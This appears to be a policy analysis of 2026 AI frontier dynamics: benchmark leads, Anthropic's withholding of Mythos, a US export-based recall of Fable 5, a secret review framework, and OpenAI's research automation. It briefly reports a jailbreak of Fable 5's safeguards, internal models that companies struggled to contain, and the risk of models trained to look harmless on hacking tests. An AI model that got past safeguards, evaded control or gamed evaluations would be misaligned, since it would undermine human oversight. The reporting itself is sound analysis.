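The formula does reasonably well on average, predicting 97 days when rivals took 114. It predicts single cases poorly, missing by ten weeks on average and by five months once. The November miss, of about four months, was larger than all but one of these. Some of the actual figures also depend on small differences in score. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, fell 0.15 points short of o3 in July 2025, far less than the margin of error. Counting it as a match would cut the time rivals took to match o3 from 216 days to 84. But counting near misses like this one barely changes the median, which stays between three and four months.

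Without OpenAI, the public frontier would have run three or four months behind its actual course for most of two years, assuming the other companies had done the same work at the same time. Anthropic set one record in the period, which lasted about twelve weeks, from June until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. No developer in these figures had a long enough lead to hold the public frontier back by a year.

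### Removing two or three developers

Sacks's claim was about the leading companies as a group, and the same formula can estimate their combined effect. The next table shows the results at three dates without Anthropic, without Anthropic and OpenAI, and without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The delays assume progress of 14 points a year.

| Developers removed | Mid-August 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
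|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.8 points, 3 weeks | 5 points, 4 months | About 0 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 5 points, 4 months | 8 points, 7 months | 8 points, 7 months |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 5 points, 4 months | 13 to 17 points, 11 to 15 months | 13 to 17 points, 11 to 15 months |

The August column comes from Epoch AI's list. In that month, Google's departure would have changed nothing, because the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Google's best model. By November, Google was well ahead of everyone except Anthropic and OpenAI, so its participation would have added several months to a joint slowdown.

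The November figures for two or three developers are less certain. They use Gemini 4 Argon's October score of 166 for Google, which has since released Gemini 4 Neon. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call Neon an impressive improvement, though still overrated, so seven months is probably too high for the end of November. For the remaining developers, the upper figure of 17 points applies if they had not improved on their best August score, 157, and the lower figure applies if they had kept up with the trend and reached about 161.

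The pace is also uncertain. The rate of 14 points a year comes mostly from OpenAI's models, and companies outside the leading three have been slower. Their best score rose from 139.7 (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) to 157.3 (Kimi K3, July 2026), or about 12 points a year. At that pace, a 13-point gain takes 13 months. But if Fable 5.2 marks the start of a faster trend for everyone, all the delays would be shorter, by 30 percent if the pace were 20 points a year.

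The past record suggests somewhat shorter delays for all three together. Developers outside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took 194 days to match GPT-5, 182 to match Gemini 3 Pro and 217 to match GPT-5.2 Pro, or six to seven months. A joint halt by the three would probably delay the public frontier by between half a year and a little over a year, roughly two to four times the delay one company can typically cause alone. Only the top of that range is comparable to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted for alignment research.

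Anthropic and OpenAI set 11 of the 13 records and held a clear joint lead in November, which supports Sacks's description of them as the frontier. But the figures don't support the idea that either company could slow the frontier much by itself. The two were level in mid-November, so if either had dropped out, the direct effect on the top score would have been close to zero.

### What a single score hides

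The index measures general ability, but Lee also reports versions for particular fields, and a company can matter more in one field than in another. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led in mathematics with a record 170 but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Removing Anthropic at that point would have lowered the software frontier by three points without changing the general frontier. A company in second place overall can therefore still affect the direction of progress, and its choice matters more if it leads in an ability that speeds up AI research, as software engineering does.

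Most other tests also show the two leaders close together. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 65 percent of the available marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong repeated the exercise in November with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. On GDPx, which Kan and colleagues built from 206 tasks in fields including chip design, biology and law, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall but was weak at software engineering. OpenAI's and Anthropic's relative strengths had apparently not changed since September.

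### Whether the rest would keep the same pace

All these calculations assume that the remaining developers carry on as before. This is the method's weakest assumption, because companies learn from each other. A leader's release shows its rivals what is possible, and they can study the model or train their own on its answers (distillation). The wish to beat the leader may also motivate them.

A small extension of the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a follower gains *g* points a year from its own work, plus an amount that grows with its distance from the leader, since there is more to copy when it is further behind:

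pace = *g* + *k* × gap

Suppose also that the leader advances at 14 points a year and the follower stays five points behind, with half of its pace coming from copying. Then *g* is 7 and *k* is 1.4. If the leader halts, the follower slows down as the gap closes. It reaches the leader's level in (1/*k*) × ln(1 + *k* × 5/*g*) years, or about six months, rather than the four that the simple formula predicts. The larger effect comes afterwards, when the follower has nobody to copy and advances at only 7 points a year. One year after the halt, the frontier has risen by 3.5 points, compared with 9 under the simple formula and 14 without a halt. The halt has then delayed the frontier by nine months, and the delay keeps growing.

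The opposite can happen if the leader's staff, customers and chips go to its rivals. Suppose this raises the follower's pace from 14 to 18 points a year. The follower makes up its five-point deficit to the halted leader in a little over three months. It also gains four points a year on the path the frontier would have taken, so it reaches that path after 15 months, and from then on the frontier is further ahead than if the leader had carried on. The size of this effect depends on the kind of halt. A company that stops training but still serves customers keeps its revenue and most of its chips, so its rivals gain less.

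The figures in both examples are invented, and the available evidence does not show which example is closer to the truth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the index to estimate how fast algorithms improve, but this estimate counts an idea the same way whether a company copied it or found it independently. The followers' steady lag is also ambiguous. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model trails the leaders by six to seven months in cybersecurity. A follower would show this pattern if it copied everything six months late or if it worked independently with fewer chips.

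The two explanations lead to different predictions for a period when the leaders' public scores stop rising, as they nearly did in the summer of 2026. Between late April and the end of August, the public record rose only from 161.7 to 162.5. Over roughly the same period, the best score from any company other than Anthropic and OpenAI rose from 154.6 to 157.3, or about 9 points a year, which is slower than the trend but well above zero. This is slight evidence against the view that followers depend entirely on new releases by the leaders. But the followers were still several points behind and had older models left to learn from, and the 2.7-point rise is within the margin of error.

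Reasoning models are a better example of one company's influence because their arrival changed the pace of progress. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek and Google had reasoning models out by late January 2025, and Anthropic by late February. The speed of the response suggests that rivals either were already working on the idea or found it easy to reproduce. If OpenAI's absence had delayed the idea by six months for everyone, the frontier would have risen at 6 points a year instead of 14 over those months. It would then have been four points lower, which is three to four months of progress at the faster rate. A two-year delay would have left it 16 points lower. So a single developer can have a much larger effect than its lead suggests, but only if it has an idea that others would otherwise take years to find.

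A developer's lead is generally a reasonable first estimate of how much a short halt would set back the frontier, because rivals mostly finish what they have already begun. The estimate becomes unreliable after about a year, when what rivals learn or take over from the halted company has had time to affect their progress.

### The models the index cannot see

Epoch AI can only score models it can test, and it often can't test the strongest ones. Even a public model may score below its real ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations Anthropic has approved. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by deeplearning.ai, describes how these safeguards affected tests of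 the earlier Fable 5. When the safeguards flagged a question, the system either refused to answer or passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which happened on about 8 percent of the tasks in one prominent index. Evaluators had to decide whether to count a refusal as a failure, and they could not independently test the corresponding Mythos model.

Restricted models can stay ahead of the public frontier for some time. On the cybersecurity version of the index, Mantell and Stewart list Claude Mythos Preview at 165 in April, above GPT-5.5 at 162. Epoch AI's list of general records has no entry for Mythos Preview and shows OpenAI in the lead that month. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cybersecurity scores rest on only a few tests, so the three-point difference may not be exact.

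On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and have had trouble containing or controlling them in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

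Axios gave no scores, so any estimate of the hidden gap is a guess. If a company holds a model for six months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and scores rise 14 points a year, its best internal model is about seven points ahead of its best public one. With the public record at 174, that would put the capability frontier near 181. The gap could be larger if progress has sped up or if companies decide to keep their best models unreleased.

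This also limits what anyone can conclude from the tie in November, because one company could be far ahead in private even when the two are level in public. If Anthropic's best internal model were at 188 and OpenAI's at 181, Anthropic's departure could delay the capability frontier by six months without lowering the public record. OpenAI could just as easily be the one ahead. Outsiders can't tell which is the case, and each company knows only its own position.

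Because the capability frontier includes unreleased models, withholding a release does not lower it. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5.2 to itself in November, the public record would have stayed at 169 for about another week, and the capability frontier would have been the same. Developers can slow the capability frontier directly only by training less or by no longer using strong models to develop the next ones. Withholding a release might still slow other developers, who would have less to copy and less reason to hurry. But if both leading developers respond to their employees' fears by keeping their best models internal while they continue to train, the index will flatten and the capability frontier will keep rising.

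## Anthropic's Mythos models: withheld by the company, then restricted by the government

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic kept its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public without being ordered to. In June, following a US government order, it withdrew two newer models of the same family three days after launching them. The worry both times was that the models could help people break into computers.

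### Anthropic's own decision

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had built, and said it would not release the model to the public. In the company's tests, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders can use this skill to repair software, but attackers can use it too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and tests, gives this dual use as the main reason for withholding the model.

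Anthropic did give access to a limited group of partners that maintain important software, but only for cybersecurity work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. So Google, which trains its own frontier models, could use a rival's best model while the public could not.

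Anthropic made the decision itself. Outside testers, including government organisations, had examined the model and the company used their results, but none had a vote. Anthropic's written safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the decision. Earlier versions of that policy required Anthropic to decide whether each model needed the protections of a particular "AI Safety Level". Version 3, adopted in February 2026, relies more on overall judgement. The company publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models, and when it releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes its assessment of the risks. Its experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and a company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision.

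For Mythos Preview the process produced four findings:

- The risk that the model would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons was very low but not negligible.
- The risk from new kinds of such weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model.
- The risk from the model acting against its developers' intentions was very low, but higher than for earlier models.
- The model could not yet speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one, though Anthropic held this conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.

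None of the four is about cyberattacks, the danger that worried the company, and none prevented a release. Anthropic could therefore have sold the model to everyone without breaking its own rules. A footnote in the system card states that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from the policy.

Outsiders also have trouble holding the company to those rules. The post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed a deadline in its own policy. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and revised it twice in the first four months of the year, so it largely decides what happens after a breach.

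Anthropic opened the model to wide internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. This was the company's first such review. By April, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff were using the model heavily to write code and generate data, and in research, model training and security, sometimes with little human involvement. In the same document, Anthropic acknowledges errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors were dangerous at the model's level of ability, but judged that more capable models would require greater care.

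The April decision supports one part of what Sacks said in September. It shows that a leading developer can give up sales for safety reasons without a licence, an antitrust waiver or an agreement with its rivals. But Anthropic gave up only sales. It could still use the model to help build the next one, and it launched a stronger model nine weeks after the announcement.

### The June executive order

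Mythos Preview also prompted a debate in Washington about who should see such models first. President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked parts of it. The postponement reportedly followed calls from Sacks and other technology industry figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). A planned review period reportedly shrank from 90 days to 30 after lobbying (Chatham House, 2026, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*). Trump signed the narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

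The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up a review that works as follows:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
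2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building will count as one.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

The period ends when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though newspapers usually described it as a review before release. It can still begin after the developer has started using the model. If the order had been in force in the spring and Anthropic had allowed the full 30 days before its announcement of 7 April, officials would have received Mythos Preview on 8 March, twelve days after Anthropic's staff began using it.

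The order's disclaimer of licensing is also narrower than many summaries suggest. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. It does not stop an agency from requiring a licence under another law, and section 5(a) leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those existing powers ten days after the signing.

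### From launch to recall in three days

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Like the later 5.2 pair, they were one model with and without extra safeguards, and Anthropic called the model its most capable yet. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped the company test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of tasks.

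Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a more limited one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials about it, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and had less than ninety minutes to comply.

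News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes from the letter, which required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

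The order restricted foreigners' access and did not mention American customers. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. This withdrew a product that, by the company's account, was available to hundreds of millions of people.

The two sides disagreed about what Amazon had found, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. Sacks, defending the administration, described a jailbreak serious enough to make the model work as a cyber weapon. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique consisted mainly of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned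 up a few minor, previously known flaws.

Anthropic later tested its reply, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do this too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with access to the models and Amazon's report could check it, and the government published no evidence against it. If Anthropic is right, the standard behind the letter would have applied to almost every capable model on the market. Yet Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict the others.

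### Whether using a model counts as an export

The government had no licensing law for AI, so it used a law on exports. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, makes it possible to follow the legal reasoning step by step:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that has military uses. The detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations.
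2. Under these rules, the department can send one company an "is informed" letter. It tells the company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that a certain transaction now needs a licence.
3. Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. It also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology.
4. The letter required a licence for sending the models abroad and for "deemed exports". A deemed export takes place inside the United States, when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there.

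The Commerce Department has often used "is informed" letters to stop American firms from selling chip technology to particular buyers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the breadth of this letter was unprecedented. It covered every foreign national, including British and Canadian users, although the rule it cited is about military intelligence in a short list of countries.

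The larger doubt is whether a customer who uses Fable 5 receives an export at all. The model runs on computers that Anthropic controls, and the customer gets answers to requests but never sees the weights, design or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology is not alone a "release" of it, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would bring foreign remote access to controlled technology under those rules. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the rules did not already cover such access.

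The government could reply that foreign companies can copy the technology through distillation, by training their own models on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese developers doing this. But the export rules treat a similar case differently. Giving a foreigner a program in the form that a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though someone could, with much effort, work out the source code from it. The government could also argue that the model's answers are themselves controlled technology if they contain information needed to build, say, a tool for cyberattacks. That theory could support restricting dangerous answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole.

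How strong the legal case is therefore depends on what the government tries to control:

| What the government controls | Whom this affects | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who work with them, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguably, but the June letter did not single them out |
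| Any use of the hosted model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because the user receives a service |

Anthropic could also have argued that the rules exempt software that is already widely available. The administration had given up a more orderly method a year earlier, in May 2025, when the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the public list of controlled items.

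Anthropic, anxious to get its models back, did not pursue the legal questions, but others did. On 18 June, members of the House wrote to the Commerce Department about what they called a significant new use of export powers, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government. A week later Lutnick lifted the controls, which removed the most urgent reason to settle the question in court.

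A legal power can be effective even when its validity is doubtful. A company given ninety minutes to comply, under threat of prosecution, will switch the model off first and dispute the order afterwards. A judge may find months later that the company never had to comply, but by then the government will have got the shutdown it wanted.

### How the models came back

On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the letter as allowing access for foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of institutions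 at any time.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to users worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 was still limited to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was negotiating with the government over access for others, including partners abroad. The European Union had secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of talks, but lost it within days.

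In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company had also promised to give the government expanded access to important new models before release, share information about jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It said it wanted rules of this kind written into law and applied equally to every developer.

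Lutnick wrote afterward that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" is accurate, because the government examined the model, obtained changes to it and promises from Anthropic, and then let it be sold. Drug regulators work in much the same way, except that they start before a drug goes on sale and publish their criteria beforehand.

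### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

It was at first unclear whether the government had singled out Anthropic or was starting a policy for the whole industry, a question that was settled by the case of OpenAI's next model (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*).

OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but when it showed the model to the government before launch, the government asked for a narrower release. OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working towards general release as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

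OpenAI accepted a twelve-day delay because the government asked for it, with no export letter involved. The company complained that reviews of this kind were not sustainable.

The executive order was supposed to turn such requests into a regular procedure. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for it to be published. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the framework, while developers of open-source models had mostly been left out. Large companies can therefore prepare for the review while they are still building a model, whereas a small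 company may not know whether its model is covered.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. In October Conner said that outsiders could not find out, among other things, which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to hand over the key documents.

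Some of this secrecy has a good reason. If the government published its tests of hacking ability, developers could train their models to look harmless on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worry officials most. But that reason does not apply to the deadlines, the list of officials who decide, or what a developer can do if it disagrees.

### Licensing or improvisation

Conner makes the fullest case that these steps amount to licensing, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step created a licence, but that together they gave the president control over which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. OpenAI's agreement was only formally voluntary, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What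 Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same view from the other side of politics. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme would turn into compulsory approval, and saw the events of June as confirmation.

Others thought the government was improvising. Semafor described a framework "built on the fly", and Chatham House described a shift towards ad hoc government control. Considerable evidence supports this view. The restrictions on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks and rested on an untried legal theory. They also came during a separate dispute, in which Anthropic was challenging in court the Pentagon's decision earlier in the year to designate it a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. Someone who looked only at the first two weeks could reasonably conclude that the government was punishing an opponent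 or had panicked over one report.

GPT-5.6 is hard to fit into that account. OpenAI was on good terms with the administration, and nobody had publicly reported a jailbreak of its model, yet it too waited for approval. A rough calculation shows why a request could be enough to make it wait. OpenAI lost twelve days of full sales by waiting, but refusing would have risked a recall like Anthropic's. If a recall loses *L* days of sales and the chance of one is *p*, waiting loses less on average whenever *p* × *L* is more than 12. Anthropic's recall of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, and for a recall of that length OpenAI should wait only if it puts the chance at about 63 percent or more. But in June nobody could know how long a recall would last. If OpenAI feared one of three months, a chance of about 13 percent was enough to justify waiting. The calculation leaves out the possible prosecution and the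 disruption to customers who would have built their work on the recalled model.

So a single use of the export power changed what every later request meant. The arrangement was improvised at first, but by July it worked as prior approval for the release of the most capable American models. It still lacks most of what makes a licensing system tolerable for applicants. Unlike an applicant for an ordinary licence, a developer doesn't know the criteria, has no date by which it will hear, and can appeal only through a lawsuit that takes far longer than the delay it would contest. The minister can also change the terms when he likes. Conner points out that a president could use such a system to favour a company in which his family has invested, and that outsiders might never learn of it.

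It is harder to say how the system has worked since August, because the framework is unpublished. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2 all came out in the autumn, but outsiders can't tell which of them the government reviewed or whether it asked for changes. The review does not seem to have slowed competition much, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days after Fable 5.2. If the government had GPT-6.2 Astra for a full 30 days before its release, OpenAI must have handed it over by mid-October, before Fable 5.2 was out.

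In June, Sacks defended an order that made Anthropic apply for a licence, and in September he told the company that it needed nobody's approval. These positions are consistent because they concern opposite decisions. Releasing a model became harder in the summer of 2026 and may now require the government's consent, but a developer still needs no consent to withhold a model or to stop building.

### What the government stopped

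Both government interventions came late in the life of a model that already existed. The table compares them with Anthropic's own decision in April.

| | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview (April) | Government restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Government asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of new models | Continued | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| Internal use | Continued | Forbidden to foreign employees for two weeks | Not restricted |
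| Selected partners | Had access | Lost access; more than 100 US institutions got Mythos 5 on 26 June | Had access, with their names known to the government |
| General public | Never had access | Lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days | Waited at least 12 days |

The effect on the public frontier was small. For 19 days, the best model available to the public was GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 0.8 points below Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, or about three weeks of progress.

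The letter affected the capability frontier only by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5. If half of the company's researchers were foreign nationals and had done no work for the 14 days of the ban, Anthropic would have lost the equivalent of one week of research, or about 0.3 points on the index. The real loss was almost certainly smaller, because these employees could still use every other Anthropic model. The company could let its American staff keep using Mythos 5 throughout, and it spent the two weeks training a new classifier.

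Chatham House concludes that clamping down on models just before release does not slow the frontier. The direct effects support this, and the indirect effects might even be counterproductive. Developers now risk delay or recall when they release a model but not when they use it internally, so a developer worried about the government has a reason to keep a strong model inside the company for longer and use it to build the next one. The government would then be reviewing models that their developers had already surpassed internally.

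The ban on foreign employees was the only part of the June letter that could have slowed Anthropic's research, had it lasted longer. It also had the firmest basis in export law, since these employees may work with the weights themselves. AI companies depend heavily on researchers from abroad, and Rozenshtein warns that shutting them out would make it very difficult to attract such people and could threaten the American lead. A ban could also keep away some of the staff who know how to fix the problem that worries the government. Lutnick dropped it for Mythos 5 after two weeks, four days before he restored public access to Fable 5.

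## OpenAI's automated research programme and its training pauses

OpenAI made some of its most important decisions of 2026 long before any model reached government review. It built AI systems to take over parts of its own research, and between July and October it repeatedly stopped or restricted training for safety reasons.

### Two deadlines

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* recounts that in October 2025 Altman announced the goals of building an AI system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that the company met the first deadline. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher planned for 2028 would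 work under human supervision to advance both AI methods and alignment.

OpenAI approved these goals itself, and no law required it to ask anyone else. Its internal safety procedure, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers how to contain a dangerous capability but not whether the company should aim for it. Under the framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

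This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public position. In June the company wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", in a report quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. In September it added that whether to pursue full recursive self-improvement must depend on informed democratic choices. Publishing its progress informs the public but leaves the decision with OpenAI. The company could reply that a target date does not commit it to proceed, that it has promised to slow or stop if it cannot make a system safe, and that publication lets people object, but it had already reached the first goal by the time it published these detailed figures.

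On the weekend of the announcement, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

### What the agents could do by October

OpenAI first measured how much its researchers use coding agents. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at list prices. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's follow-up report in November, gave a figure of $2,400. Before June the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the human researchers, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. As eWeek points out, this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Hours that agents spend on useless experiments also raise the ratio.

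The share of researchers' tasks that agents finish is a more informative measure. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could manage at a success rate of around a quarter to a third had at least doubled in seven months.

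These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. The rates understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to pick tasks the agents are good at. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases with an uncertain outcome.

The results also show how much the intern claim depends on its definition. OpenAI wrote that definition, ran the test and announced the result. An intern is supposed to handle some tasks that take days, but in October agents working alone still failed at almost two thirds of tasks that take four to eight hours. In the six months before the September announcement, more than half of the successes on tasks of that length needed at least one human intervention. The claim can still be true, because an intern works under direction.

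*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside evidence for the trend. It reports METR's finding that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. However, METR tested public models, not the stronger ones that developers may be using internally.

Anthropic publishes different measures. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code in June, according to Axios, and more than 90 percent in September, according to Anthropic's October securities filing. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

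These figures do not show which company has automated more of its research. OpenAI's rate is the share of delegated tasks that succeed, whereas Anthropic's is the share of all research work that Claude leads. A company whose agents succeed at half of a few small tasks may be much less automated than one whose agents often fail but lead a quarter of all research work.

The figures also do not translate directly into speed. If agents instantly finish a share *s* of a fixed amount of work and people do the rest at the same speed as before, the whole job goes 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast, which is 1.35 times when *s* is 26 percent. The true gain could be smaller, because agents take time and people have to check their work. It could also be larger, because agents help with the other 74 percent and run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. OpenAI expects overall progress to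 lag behind its own measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck and compute is limited. Its researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August, but they also had much more compute than in 2025.

### How far OpenAI chose which abilities would improve

OpenAI aimed for research ability and got it roughly on schedule, which suggests that a developer's choices set the direction of progress. But programming may just be easy to teach, because a computer can check whether a program works and reward the model when it does. Anthropic's figures rose over the same months, which fits both explanations, since both companies wanted this ability and could check programs in the same way.

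OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. The company's aims probably don't explain this gap, because it has good reason to automate both kinds of work, and better serving code would save it money immediately. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the weakness as one in core software engineering. Ease of checking does not fully explain the gap either, because engineers can test serving code for correctness and speed. Serving code may be harder to write because it has to fit into large systems, although success rates alone cannot confirm this.

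A developer may also discover a model's ability only after training it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The ability was hardly an accident, since OpenAI trains some models specifically for cybersecurity, but the company got its first evidence that Astra might have reached this level on 7 August, when it was already preparing the model for release.

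Developers' choices therefore seem to set the broad direction, while technical difficulty affects the order in which abilities arrive. In September, Anthropic led in software engineering and OpenAI led in mathematics. Technical difficulty cannot easily explain this difference, because it was much the same for both companies. Different training choices are the most likely cause, though differences in staff and data may also have contributed.

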